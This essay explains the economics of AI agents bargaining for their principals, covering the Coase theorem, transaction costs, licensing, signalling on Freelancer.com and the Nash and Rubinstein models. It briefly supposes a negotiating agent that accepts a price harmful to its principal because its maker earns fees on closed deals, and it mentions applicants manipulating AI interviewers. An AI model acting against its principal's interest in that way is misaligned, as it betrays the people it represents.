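# Frictionless bargaining between AI agents: what it would change and what could fail

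## What it means for bargaining to be free of friction

Frictionless bargaining is negotiation in which finding a partner, exchanging offers and drafting an agreement take almost no time, effort or money. Economists have used the idea since the 1960s as a thought experiment about markets and the law. It now has practical relevance because AI agents (software systems that pursue a goal with little supervision) have begun to shop, negotiate and handle paperwork for people and firms, known as their principals. The prospect of agents negotiating at any hour for only the price of computation has revived an old economic question about whether people who could bargain without friction would still miss deals that benefit everyone involved.

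Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, negotiating terms, and monitoring and enforcing the agreement. The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no deal, and the surplus is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal. An outcome is efficient when no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. Economists often use the simpler test of whether the outcome produces the highest total value. The two tests agree whenever the parties can pay each other, because if the total could be higher, they could raise it and use a payment to make both better off.

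### Coase's argument

The modern discussion starts with the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which considers businesses whose activity harms their neighbours. Economists in the tradition of Arthur Pigou usually recommended making such a business pay damages, taxing it, or keeping it out of the district. Coase objected that the harm runs in both directions. A confectioner's machinery may disturb the doctor next door, but silencing it harms the confectioner. Coase argued that the problem is to avoid the more serious harm.

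His main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops each year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he pays the farmer $3 for keeping that steer. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give it up, so he forgoes $3 by keeping it. The third steer costs him the same under either rule, and he keeps it only if the meat is worth more than all his costs, including the $3. The herd ends up the same size under both rules as long as bargaining is free.

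*The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), a history of the debate that followed, separates two claims. The efficiency claim is that the parties will bargain their way to the most valuable use of the land. The invariance claim is that they will reach the same use whoever holds the legal right at the start. Coase stated three assumptions: that farmer and cattle-raiser sell in competitive markets, that transactions cost nothing, and that the law has already settled who holds which right, since otherwise there is nothing to trade. George Stigler later introduced the name "Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook.

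Coase called the assumption of costless transactions "very unrealistic" and listed what it leaves out: finding whom to deal with, telling them that one wants to deal and on what terms, negotiating, drawing up the contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it. When these steps are costly, Coase argued, people rearrange their rights only if the gain exceeds the cost of doing so, and the law's initial allocation of rights affects how much the economy produces.

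Smoke from a factory may affect a vast number of people in many different trades, and handling the problem through private bargains, or by bringing all the activities inside one firm, may be very costly. Coase thought government regulation was most likely to improve matters in cases like this. He did not think it always would, because regulation has costs too, and sometimes leaving the nuisance alone costs least.

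### A factory, a neighbour and a silencer

If a factory's noise costs its only neighbour $100 and a silencer that removes the noise costs $65, installing the silencer is efficient because it costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose first that the factory's owner has the right to make noise. At the disagreement point, the noise continues, the neighbour loses 100 and the owner loses nothing. A deal in which the neighbour pays the owner to install the silencer creates a surplus of 35. The owner will accept any price above 65, and the neighbour will pay any price below 100. If finding a lawyer, meeting and drafting terms cost 40, bargaining costs more than the surplus, so the noise continues. If those steps cost 5, the deal goes ahead and leaves 30 for the two to share.

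If the neighbour has the right to quiet instead, the owner could try to buy permission to make noise, but the neighbour would want at least 100 for it and the silencer costs only 65. The owner therefore installs the silencer without negotiating. For simplicity, the table assumes that the neighbour bears the costs of bargaining.

| Who starts with the right | Cost of bargaining | Result | Neighbour | Owner | Total cost |
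|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 40 | Noise continues | Loses 100 | Loses nothing | 100 |
| Owner | 5 | Owner installs silencer | Pays a price of 65 to 95, plus 5 | Gains 0 to 30 | 70 |
| Neighbour | Any | Owner installs silencer | Loses nothing | Loses 65 | 65 |

When bargaining is cheap, the owner installs the silencer under either rule and the rule determines only who pays for it, but when bargaining is expensive, the rule determines whether the silencer is installed at all. The holder of a right to make noise does not always benefit from high bargaining costs. If the silencer cost 120 instead of 65, it would be more efficient to put up with the noise. An owner whose neighbour had a right to quiet would then want to buy permission to make noise for between 100 and 120, but bargaining costs of 40 would block that deal too. The owner would have to install a silencer that costs more than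 the harm it prevents.

The example also simplifies by treating the neighbour's loss as a fixed 100. People with little money may be unable to pay for things they value a great deal. A neighbour with savings of 50 and no way to borrow cannot buy the silencer, even if talking is free, but would have quiet if the law had granted it from the start. People also tend to ask more for giving up a right than they would pay to acquire it. A neighbour who would pay only 60 for quiet, but would want 100 to surrender it, gets the silencer only if the law grants a right to quiet. Coase thought that effects of wealth were normally too small to matter. Medema replies that a theorem cannot rest on what is normally true, and he keeps the invariance claim only under extra conditions that rule such effects out. The efficiency claim, which matters most for what follows, does not need those conditions.

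### The premises of the argument

The step from cheap bargaining to an efficient outcome takes more than cheapness. For parties who negotiate through agents, it rests on five premises:

1. The parties can find each other, talk and draft terms at little cost.
2. Each side knows what the possible outcomes are worth to the other.
3. Agreements bind, so that each side can rely on the other to perform.
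4. Everyone whom the outcome affects takes part in the bargain.
5. Those who negotiate act for their principals, and accept or refuse terms as the principals would if they understood them.

Under these conditions, bargaining ends at an efficient outcome. Suppose the parties are about to settle on an inefficient one. Then some alternative, perhaps with a payment attached, would make at least one of them better off and none of them worse off. Someone who stands to gain can propose it, because making a proposal takes little effort. The others can see that it is an improvement, can count on receiving what it promises them, and have no reason to refuse. Everyone affected takes part in the bargaining, so the improvement does not harm anyone outside it. The bargaining stops only when no such proposal remains.

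The silencer deal can fail at each point even when talking takes no time or effort. An owner who does not know the neighbour's loss may hold out for 95 when the loss is 80. If nothing binds the owner, he can take the neighbour's money and switch the silencer off at night, and a neighbour who expects this will not pay. If the harm of 100 were spread over ten households, each might wait for the others to pay for quiet that all of them would enjoy. If the maker of the neighbour's agent earns a fee on every closed deal, the agent might agree to a price of 105, which would leave the neighbour worse off than the noise did.

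Frictionless bargaining also assumes that the parties are rational, that their starting rights are clear, and that they will agree on some division of the gain rather than fight over it until it is lost. The legal economist Robert Cooter challenged the last assumption with a "Hobbes theorem", which holds that people may never agree on how to split a surplus. Medema holds that full information in effect rules out such strategic behaviour. But full information may not be enough, because an owner and a neighbour who both know that 35 is at stake can still each insist on 30 of it.

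Much of the sixty-year debate over the Coase theorem is about how many of these premises the phrase "zero transaction costs" already includes. On a narrow reading, it covers only the cost of meeting and doing the paperwork, which is roughly the first premise on the list. Medema concludes that the theorem is then false, because strategic behaviour can still block an efficient deal. On a broad reading, the phrase also covers the cost of information and of establishing complete property rights, so without transaction costs everyone knows everything relevant about everyone else. The theorem is then true, but critics call it a tautology. Medema accepts the broad reading and replies that every provable theorem is a tautology in that sense. He treats the theorem as a benchmark that no actual policy problem matches. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, argues that the theorem is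 important only if efficient negotiation is likely.

Evidence that AI agents lower the cost of negotiating concerns only the narrow reading of "frictionless", on which the theorem fails. The premise that negotiators faithfully represent their parties hardly arises in Coase's example, because the farmer and the cattle-raiser speak for themselves. It becomes important when software negotiates for them.

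### Who gets the surplus

Even if every premise holds, the conclusion doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gain. With free bargaining, any price between 65 and 100 gets the silencer installed, and all of those prices are efficient. At 66 the neighbour keeps 34 of the 35 gained, and at 99 the neighbour keeps 1. Coase acknowledged this in one of his variations, where the farmer plants a strip of land that the cattle will trample anyway, and the cattle-raiser would be better off paying him to leave it bare. Coase set limits on the payment, including the cost of a fence, and said that within those limits the amount would depend on the "shrewdness" of the two as bargainers.

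Who holds the right at the start affects what each side gains or loses more than negotiating skill does. In the silencer example, the neighbour loses nothing if they have the right to quiet, but pays between 65 and 100 for the same quiet if they don't. This holds however good the negotiators are, and optimists about AI bargaining accept it. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, imagines agents settling disputes over traffic, noise and building through millions of small payments. He grants that the initial allocation of rights decides who ends up richer, and calls it a constitutional choice that agents can make explicit but cannot make for people.

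### Three things that "frictionless" can mean

Discussions of AI agents tend to run together three conditions that the premises keep apart: cheap communication, checkable information and enforceable promises.

Cheap communication is the condition that agents plainly meet, or soon will. Finding partners, exchanging offers and drafting terms all involve working with text and data, and Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to do this work at very low marginal cost. Krier suggests that what costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in computation. Those figures are illustrative, but it is hard to doubt that costs will fall. Cheaper communication may not always help, however. It makes threats cheaper as well as offers, and Medema notes that free communication could make agreement less likely for this reason.

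An agent can instantly tell the factory owner, "this noise costs my principal 100", but sending the claim faster does not make it easier to check or more believable. Krier hopes that agents will know their principals' preferences in fine detail, and that well-designed rules will reward agents for reporting them honestly. But an agent that knows a preference may be unable to prove it to an opponent, and a good agent for the neighbour may have reason not to reveal the true number.

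The sharpest disagreement concerns enforceable promises. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a research programme at the British government's agency for high-risk science, opens by claiming that AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements, but the body of the plan is more cautious about enforcement. It proposes to fund tools that would let agents verify one another's conduct and bind themselves to a course of action. It describes the most secure of these, which rely on cryptography, as not yet practical for many applications. Secure hardware, meaning chips that can certify which program they are running, is practical now but gives weaker guarantees. ARIA expects to open its public testing ground for such tools in early 2027. One of the exploratory projects it has funded, which Marro describes in *Benchmarking automated mechanism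 design*, deals with contract enforcement between AI agents that do not trust each other, which suggests that much of the problem still needs research.

Enforcing some promises takes little new technology. An escrow account could hold the neighbour's payment until a noise meter confirms that the silencer works. But someone has to trust the meter, and the owner may remove the silencer a year after being paid. Krier expects escrow and reputation to do much of the enforcement, but still wants courts as a backstop that can make a company pay when it refuses. He concedes that this does not help with governments, which have no outside enforcer.

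None of the three conditions covers the premise about negotiators and their principals. ARIA treats it as a separate problem, on the view that work on secure coordination can begin even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This is a reasonable way to divide up research, but the Coasean conclusion requires both secure coordination and agents that accurately represent their principals' wishes. If two agents mistook those wishes, a perfectly secure contract between them would hold the factory owner and the neighbour to terms that neither wanted.

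## Deals that become worth making when negotiation is cheap

A deal goes ahead only if its surplus exceeds its transaction costs, as the silencer deal did once bargaining cost 5 instead of 40. If costs fall that far everywhere, every deal with a surplus between 5 and 40 becomes worth making. None of these new deals can add more than 35 after costs, because a deal with a surplus above 40 would have gone ahead anyway. Large gains from new deals therefore require either many small deals or cases where the old costs were enormous, such as deals that need the agreement of thousands of people.

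Some of the added deals are small. Someone who works nights might pay up to $6 for a neighbour to start mowing at eleven instead of nine, and the neighbour might accept as little as $2, but neither will spend a quarter of an hour arranging it for a joint gain of $4. Other deals already happen in a standard form but could suit the parties better. Suppose a standard lease is worth $300 to a landlord and tenant together, and one designed around the tenant's summers abroad is worth $340. If a lawyer charges $100 to draft the special terms, they will sign the standard lease, because the special terms add only $40.

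Strangers must also pay to search before they know whether there is anyone to deal with. If one enquiry in fifty leads to a deal that gains the searcher $100, each enquiry is worth $2 on average. Enquiries that cost $5 each are therefore not worth making, but an agent that can send them for a cent each may send hundreds.

### Where agents would be used first

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to lower the costs of finding suppliers, booking them and checking that the work gets done. An agent can also ask many suppliers for quotes at once. Bargaining theorists usually assume that people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce. An agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it could start negotiating a summer rental eighteen months ahead and run many such negotiations in parallel. The larger effect may come from projects that nobody would otherwise attempt, because agents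 lower the threshold of what is "worth doing".

On this account, people are likely to adopt agents first where they already pay human intermediaries or use large platforms that match strangers, such as in property, job search, freelance work and holiday rentals. The stakes in these markets are often high, and there are many possible partners, who take a long time to compare. One side may also have far more practice. For example, a family might buy a house once a decade from people who deal in houses every day. Adoption also depends on how hard it is for people to explain what they want. A seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about schools, commuting time, light, layout and many other things, and small errors in describing them can add up.

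In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the chapter, Rothschild finds this order of adoption convincing only for the early stages. At first, agents help with single tasks in an existing routine. Later, people shift their own time towards what agents do less well. Finally, businesses rebuild the routine around agents, and at that point Rothschild expects gains from low-stakes, very high-volume transactions. Machines might buy small pieces of content for less than a cent each, with no website for a person to look at. Such a sale is worth less than a second of human attention, so it can happen only if no person is involved. Rothschild disagrees with Shahidi and colleagues mostly about timing, since they also expect agents to open up activities that are not worthwhile today.

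Rothschild also objects that researchers tend to judge agents against an almost omniscient ideal instead of the people they would replace. A shopper who can't describe what they want would confuse a human assistant too. But he distinguishes an agent that only searches and presents options from one that also completes the purchase, because a misunderstanding does much more damage once the agent can commit its principal's money.

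Neither Shahidi and colleagues nor Rothschild assumes that transaction costs will fall automatically. Many economists expected the internet to make prices for the same product converge, because comparing shops was now easy. Shahidi and colleagues note that this largely failed to happen, and that firms may respond to skilful shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. Rothschild has a similar worry about large platforms. Agents that can talk to any other agent in ordinary language would make it easy to leave a platform, so its owner has a reason to restrict them and keep communication difficult. Better software on one side will not necessarily remove transaction costs that exist because somebody profits from them.

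### Firms, markets and matching

Cheap bargaining could also change what companies make themselves and what they buy. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. A firm that can design a component in-house for $100, or buy the design for $80 after spending $30 on finding a supplier and agreeing terms, will do the work itself. If agents cut the $30 to $5, buying becomes cheaper. Shahidi and colleagues predict significant shifts in this boundary. Firms might become smaller and buy more from outside, but agents may also cut the cost of managing people and projects within a firm, which would favour larger ones, so the effect on firm size depends on which cost falls further.

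Agents might also make better matching systems practical. In the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each applicant proposes to their favourite employer. Employers provisionally keep the best proposals and reject the rest, and rejected applicants try their next choice until there are no more rejections. The result is stable, meaning that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their final matches. But the algorithm needs rankings from everyone, and few people could rank thousands of jobs. Shahidi and colleagues hope that agents will infer these rankings from plain descriptions of what people like.

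Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, is less optimistic about this step and argues that agents can easily report how much weight their principals give to a few features, but not a full ranking. Aldridge also points out that existing technical standards for agents cover their tools, payments and identity, but don't determine who gets a scarce item that many agents want. If a thousand agents can effortlessly ask for the same flat, somebody still has to choose a rule for allocating it.

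### Prices in place of uniform rules

Many uniform rules exist because exceptions take too much time and effort to negotiate. An airline cannot easily tell a life-threatening nut allergy from a mild one, and may fear that one exception would bring many other requests, so it serves nuts to everyone. Krier gives another example from a London neighbourhood that closed its streets to through traffic at certain hours, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. He would replace the closure with a "cut-through" fee that agents set from moment to moment, and let verified emergencies through free. The agent of a family whose child has asthma could also quote a "clean air fee" to approaching delivery trucks, and each truck's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route.

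Suppose two delivery trucks, one urgent and one routine, would each cost a street's residents $3 in fumes and noise by driving through. A detour would cost the urgent delivery $5 and the routine one $1. If the council bans trucks, the two detours cost $6. If it allows them, the residents suffer $6 of harm. With a fee of $3 per truck, the urgent truck drives through and the routine one takes the detour, so the total cost is $4, made up of $3 in harm and $1 for the detour. The fee is better than either banning or allowing both trucks as long as negotiating and collecting it costs less than $2 for the two trips.

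The family's agent would not have to mention the asthma, because a price is enough to decide the truck's route. Obadia (2026), who wrote the thesis behind ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, similarly imagines many agents, each holding its principal's private information, rather than one all-knowing system that plans for everybody.

Someone has to decide that residents may charge the truck before their agents can do so. If trucks have the right to use the street, residents must pay the routine delivery between $1 and $3 to stay away, which gives other drivers a reason to threaten to come. Krier would start with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. But households do not normally have a right to sell passage along a public road, so his example needs a new political decision. Agents would still save the council work, because it could assign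 the right once and leave the hours, vehicles and exceptions to negotiation.

Krier suggests settling commercial matters, such as delivery routes, by willingness to pay, and matters such as the character of a neighbourhood by equal votes. Residents and developers will often disagree about which kind of matter they face, and agents can't resolve that by bargaining, because each side will favour the procedure it expects to win under. Krier thinks the state must prohibit catastrophic risks such as an engineered pathogen, rather than let agents put a price on them.

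Enforcement is especially difficult for small deals. A firm that ignores a $3 fee is unlikely to be sued, because a lawsuit would cost thousands of dollars. Krier's escrow accounts and reputation systems might handle this, but they would still need a way to detect the truck and identify its owner. If that costs $4 a trip, the deal fails the threshold test even when negotiation is free. The smaller the deal, the more it depends on low monitoring costs as well as low negotiation costs.

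### Licences for creative works

Copyright is a harder test because the courts are still deciding what rights people hold. AI developers train their systems on vast numbers of books, articles and images. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the idea of paying for every one of them as "not doable", which is essentially a claim about transaction costs. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, report about 280 licensing deals between AI companies and rightsholders by April 2026. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, reportedly worth more than $250 million, could easily cover the legal fees, but a deal with an individual blogger would be too small to cover them.

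Jurcys and Fenwick propose that creators use agents to grant licences. They imagine a novelist, Alice, whose agent holds her writing and blocks access by default. A company's software requests access and states the purpose. The agent checks the request against Alice's rules, which might allow non-commercial text analysis for free and charge $0.10 for commercial use of a novel. The company's software can accept, make a counter-offer or decline. This could all happen in a fraction of a second, without Alice's involvement.

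When a developer trains a large general model, the gain from such a deal may be too small to cover even this system's transaction costs. Jurcys and Fenwick concede that a single work often adds almost nothing to a huge collection. If a novel is worth a hundredth of a cent to the developer, a transaction cost of one cent blocks the licence. They therefore claim only that agents will be useful for specialised, recent or authenticated collections and for permissions such as the use of someone's voice. A school or library could also have one agent negotiate access for all its users, which would avoid thousands of separate bargains.

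Copyright law on AI training is unsettled, which affects who has bargaining power. "Fair use" is the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. If training counts as fair use, a developer that already has a lawful copy of Alice's novel can train on it for free, and that is its disagreement point. It will pay only for what it cannot otherwise get, such as new material behind a login. If training requires permission, Alice can refuse, and her agent can ask for more. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a count of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies by late March 2026. In its legislative proposals that month, the White House took the view that training is fair use but left the question to the courts.

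Jurcys and Fenwick say that their scheme needs no reform of copyright law. They are right only in the sense that owners can already license whatever rights they have, and Alice's agent would still have to work out which rights those are. The scheme also depends on access controls that work. Labels on a web page that forbid AI training stop only the software whose makers choose to obey them, and locking Alice's next novel does nothing about copies of her last one. In the late 1990s many scholars expected copy-control software to make tiny licences practical, and later writers hoped blockchains would do the same. AI agents can also interpret an unusual request and bargain over it, but they don't settle who owns what any better than the earlier tools did.

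Even with clear rights and free communication, badly matched instructions can prevent a deal. In one of Jurcys and Fenwick's examples, Alice's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, but the buyer's agent walks away after two. A price that suits both sides may exist, but the agents never reach it. Two people would probably notice the problem and keep talking, whereas software following fixed rules could repeat the failure across thousands of negotiations.

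### When offers cost nothing to send

Making an offer takes time and money, which is a nuisance to the sender but limits how many offers other people have to read. An agent that can send an enquiry for one cent has reason to do so even for a one-in-five-thousand chance of gaining $100, since that chance is worth two cents on average. If each recipient spends a minute reading, each successful deal takes an average of more than eighty hours of other people's time. The sender doesn't pay for those hours, so it has no reason to hold back. Economists call the resulting crowding congestion.

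Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a market in which applying for work had become much easier. On Freelancer.com, employers post small digital jobs, and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. They used the platform's internal records on about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications, and compared the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 the platform also introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals.

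The average job drew 29 applications in the earlier period and 63 in the later one. Judging from clicks and the order of the applications, employers seriously considered about 12 of them before and 17 after. An application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level, while the share of jobs that employers filled hardly changed. AI may not explain the whole increase in applications, because the platform also had more newcomers. Workers without a previous job there sent 13% of applications in the earlier period and 21% in the later one.

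One remedy is to charge senders. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that platforms may charge people for each post. They also describe "pay-per-crawl", a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge AI agents for visiting their pages. A fee makes senders consider the burden they place on others. Unlike hours spent writing letters, it also goes to someone. But a fee that deters a careless company may also deter a poor applicant who is well suited to the job.

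Recipients could use agents as well. Software can read 63 proposals almost as easily as 29, so congestion may be temporary where both sides automate. But automated reading does not help if the proposals have become less informative.

### What a written application used to show

Employers can learn something from a worker's effort that they cannot learn from words alone. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, an action that takes effort reveals ability when it is easier for able people than for others. Everyone could improve their chances by putting in more effort, but only the able find it worthwhile. If the action becomes easy for everyone, employers can no longer use it to tell people apart.

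To test whether job proposals worked this way, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted its job. The nine criteria included whether the writer had read the details and understood the task. Signs of tailoring counted double, but near-copies of a worker's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between a worker first opening the job post and submitting the application, which averaged about a minute and a half in the earlier period.

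Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better to the job. Galdin and Silbert found the same pattern when they compared applications by the same worker, so it was not only because careful people write well. Workers who put in more effort were also more likely to complete the job once hired, and employers seem to have relied on tailoring as a sign of this. Among applications they considered, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better improved the worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

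In the last months of the sample, from late March 2024, the same difference in tailoring was worth only about $15 to employers. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, those with higher tailoring scores tended to have taken less time, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers had almost nothing but price to distinguish applicants, since visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Able workers did worse because they tended to have somewhat higher costs. Average wages fell by 5%, and workers' total gains from the market fell by 4% even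 though they no longer spent time writing proposals. Employers gained slightly, because lower wages outweighed the drop in workers' ability. The total surplus fell by only 1%.

These last figures come from a simulation based on small coding jobs on a single platform, and they leave out any effect of AI on how well people do the work. In the simulation, losing the signal did little damage to the market as a whole but considerably more to its best workers.

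More favourably for writing assistance, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, whose work Shahidi and colleagues cite, found that employers were more likely to hire jobseekers who had algorithmic help with their résumés. But the same help might not benefit jobseekers once everyone has it, and Galdin and Silbert designed their simulation to capture such a market-wide change.

Employers will probably look for evidence harder to fake, such as a short test or an interview. Agents could make both cheap enough to offer to every applicant. Shahidi and colleagues point to a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which AI interviewers led to better outcomes for jobseekers than human interviewers. They also warn that applicants might learn to manipulate an AI interviewer with carefully worded answers.

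## How the gains are divided when haggling costs nothing

Easier negotiation makes more deals worthwhile, but the two sides of each deal still have to agree on a price. In the silencer example, the owner will accept anything above 65 and the neighbour will pay anything below 100, which leaves 35 to share. Economists usually approach this problem with John Nash's 1950 model and Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model. Both assume that each side knows what the deal is worth to the other.

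### Nash's solution

Nash left out the haggling and looked for a rule for dividing the gains that meets four conditions. The two sides should leave no gain unused, and if their positions are identical, they should do equally well. The result should not depend on the scale used to measure either side's satisfaction. Ruling out a division they would not have chosen anyway should not change the result. Only one rule meets all four conditions, which is to choose the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points.

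At a price of 75, the neighbour gains 25 and the owner gains 10, so the product of their gains is 250. At 90, the neighbour gains 10 and the owner gains 25, so the product is again 250. The largest product, 306.25, comes at a price of 82.5, where each side gains 17.5. If an extra dollar always matters equally to both of them, Nash's solution splits the surplus in half.

The split changes if one side is more afraid of losing the deal. Suppose the neighbour's satisfaction rises only with the square root of their gain, so the first few dollars matter much more than the last few. The product is then largest at a price of about 88.33, and the neighbour keeps less than 12 of the 35 dollars. A firm that makes thousands of similar deals can be less cautious than a person who makes only one.

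Other standards of fairness would give other prices, and agents that follow incompatible standards may not agree at all.

### Taking turns to make offers

In Rubinstein's model of haggling, one side proposes a division of the surplus, and the other either accepts it or waits one period and makes a counter-proposal. They take turns until someone accepts. Each side loses by waiting, because a dollar received one period later is worth only *d* dollars today. This number, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient people.

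Suppose both sides have the same discount factor, *d*, and whoever makes the proposal gets a share *x* of the surplus. If the other side refuses, it becomes the proposer and gets *x* one period later, which is worth *dx* now. The first proposer must therefore offer at least *dx* and has no reason to offer more, so it keeps 1 − *dx*. Since the proposer's share is *x*, *x* = 1 − *dx*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + *d*).

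If *d* is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% of the surplus, or 18.42 of the 35 in the silencer deal. If *d* is 0.5, the first proposer gets two-thirds. In both cases the other side accepts the first offer, so nobody waits. The prospect of delay still affects the division because both sides know what they would lose if an offer were refused.

The first proposer has an advantage only because a counter-offer takes time. If both sides discount the future by 10% a year and can make one offer a year, the first proposer gets 52.4% of the gains. With one offer a day, that share falls to 50.01%. Software can exchange offers within seconds, so it hardly matters which agent makes the first offer.

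However, the more patient side keeps its advantage even when offers come faster. Suppose one side has a discount rate of 5% a year, meaning that it values $105 in a year as much as $100 today, and the other has a rate of 15%. With one offer a year, the patient side gets 75.9% of the gains if it proposes first and 72.3% if it proposes second. As offers come faster, both figures approach 75%, the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates, or 15/(5 + 15). The impatient side loses three times as much from delay, so it gives up more to avoid a refusal. The silencer costs 73.75 if the neighbour is the patient one and 91.25 if the owner is.

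A person's patience depends partly on their savings, how cheaply they can borrow and how urgently they need the deal. Backus and colleagues studied more than 25 million negotiations on eBay and found that more patient buyers paid lower prices.

### When waiting costs nothing

When offers come quickly, the split depends only on the ratio of the two discount rates, so rates of 0.05% and 0.15% also give the more patient side 75%. If only one side loses by waiting, the formula gives the whole surplus to the other. A person who gives up an evening to haggle with a company's software is in a similar position to the side that loses by waiting.

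If neither side loses anything by waiting, *d* equals 1 and the bargaining model no longer determines a single division. The formula 1/(1 + *d*) gives an equal split in this case only because its derivation assumed that each side gets the same share when it proposes. To drop that assumption, let *x* be the owner's share when the owner proposes and *y* the neighbour's share when the neighbour proposes. The same reasoning then gives two equations, *x* = 1 − *dy* and *y* = 1 − *dx*. As long as *d* is below 1, their only solution is *x* = *y* = 1/(1 + *d*). When *d* is 1, both equations reduce to *x* + *y* = 1, which any division satisfies.

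Suppose the owner always insists on 90 and the neighbour expects him to keep insisting. The neighbour gains nothing by refusing, because the price will still be 90 tomorrow. But the same argument supports a price of 70 if the neighbour is the one who insists. The prospect of losing something by waiting helps end haggling. Without it, the model no longer predicts a single division, and neither side has a reason to agree today instead of next month.

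AI agents make haggling almost free, but their principals may still lose something while it continues. The factory's neighbour has to live with the noise until there is a deal. In other cases, delay may do no harm for a long time. When agents negotiate a summer rental eighteen months ahead, as Shahidi and colleagues imagine, neither the owner nor the guest needs an answer yet. A deadline can end the haggling, but it makes the two sides compete to make the last offer. Whoever makes it can demand nearly everything, because the other side gets nothing by refusing.

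Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine language models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. They took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution for this game. When the instructions left out the cost of delay, the negotiations became longer, but the agents mostly behaved as before. The cost of delay is evidently not the only reason language models settle. Their developers train them to be agreeable, which probably also makes them more likely to settle.

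A principal can also choose how patient its agent is. A firm that urgently needs a part can tell its agent to act as if it could wait for months. Liang and Xu found that the patience written into the instructions accounted for 90% of the variation in how the agents in their experiment split the gains. But they told each agent how patient the other was, whereas a firm in a real market would have to convince its opponent that its agent's patience was real. If both principals asked for extreme patience, their agents would move towards the case in which the bargaining model predicts no particular division. The most patient setting also wasn't always the best in the experiment, because the best choice depended on the agent's role and the language model it ran on.

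### Better alternatives

Easy search changes the split by changing what each side can get elsewhere. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a used bicycle and its owner would sell for as little as $40. If neither has an alternative, Nash's solution gives a price of $70. Then the buyer's agent checks a thousand listings and finds an equally good bicycle for $60. The buyer will no longer pay more than $60 for the first one, and Nash's solution falls to $50. If the seller's agent also searches and finds someone who will pay $55, the price has to be between $55 and $60.

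A side that searches for alternatives therefore gets better terms, but if both sides search, there is less to haggle over. In a market with many similar bicycles and many buyers, even an excellent negotiator can't gain much. The factory and its neighbour, however, can't search for another neighbour. They may still find a substitute, such as soundproof windows, that limits what the neighbour would pay for the silencer.

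The two models differ on how much an alternative helps the buyer. In Rubinstein's model with equally patient sides, the buyer would pay about $70 for the bicycle anyway. Finding another one for $90 makes no difference if the buyer has to break off the negotiation to get it, because the seller wouldn't believe a threat to leave. Finding one for $60 forces the seller to match that price, but not to go down to $50. In Nash's solution, both alternatives improve the buyer's disagreement point, so even the $90 bicycle lowers the price. Nash's solution fits better when the buyer can rely on the alternative while the talks are stalled, or when the talks may collapse without anyone choosing to leave.

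Language models may not use their alternatives as either bargaining model assumes. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators, including in six situations where one side had more power than the other. People adapted smoothly to the situation, while the language models made extreme offers and aimed for fixed points regardless of their leverage. A better disagreement point might not get such agents a better price.

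### Estimating what the other side would pay

A seller who can estimate the most a buyer would pay can take more of the surplus. Imagine a contractor who soundproofs flats at a cost of $65 each. Half of the customers would pay up to $100 and the other half up to $85, but the contractor can't tell them apart. At a fixed price of $85, everyone buys and the contractor earns $20 per customer. At $100, only half of them buy, so the average falls to $17.50. The contractor therefore charges $85, and the customers who would have paid $100 each keep $15 of the surplus.

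If the contractor's agent can tell which customers are keener, it quotes them $100 and the rest $85. Everyone still buys, so the total surplus is the same, but the $15 that each keener customer would have saved at a single price of $85 now goes to the contractor. Economists call this first-degree price discrimination. It can also increase sales. If the less keen customers would pay only $70, a contractor with one price would choose $100 and lose half the sales, but an agent with good estimates could sell to everyone.

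Haggling is one way to make the estimate. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026, Yale University and Tsinghua University) reports 15,000 negotiations among five language models. Each model acted as buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings of consumer goods. Every agent had a secret limit on the price it could accept. In a third of the listings the limits did not overlap, so the agents should have walked away. The seller posted a price first, and the two then had up to ten rounds to agree.

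The table gives the average share of the surplus that each model took when a profitable deal was possible and the two sides reached one.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 44.9% | 72.6% |
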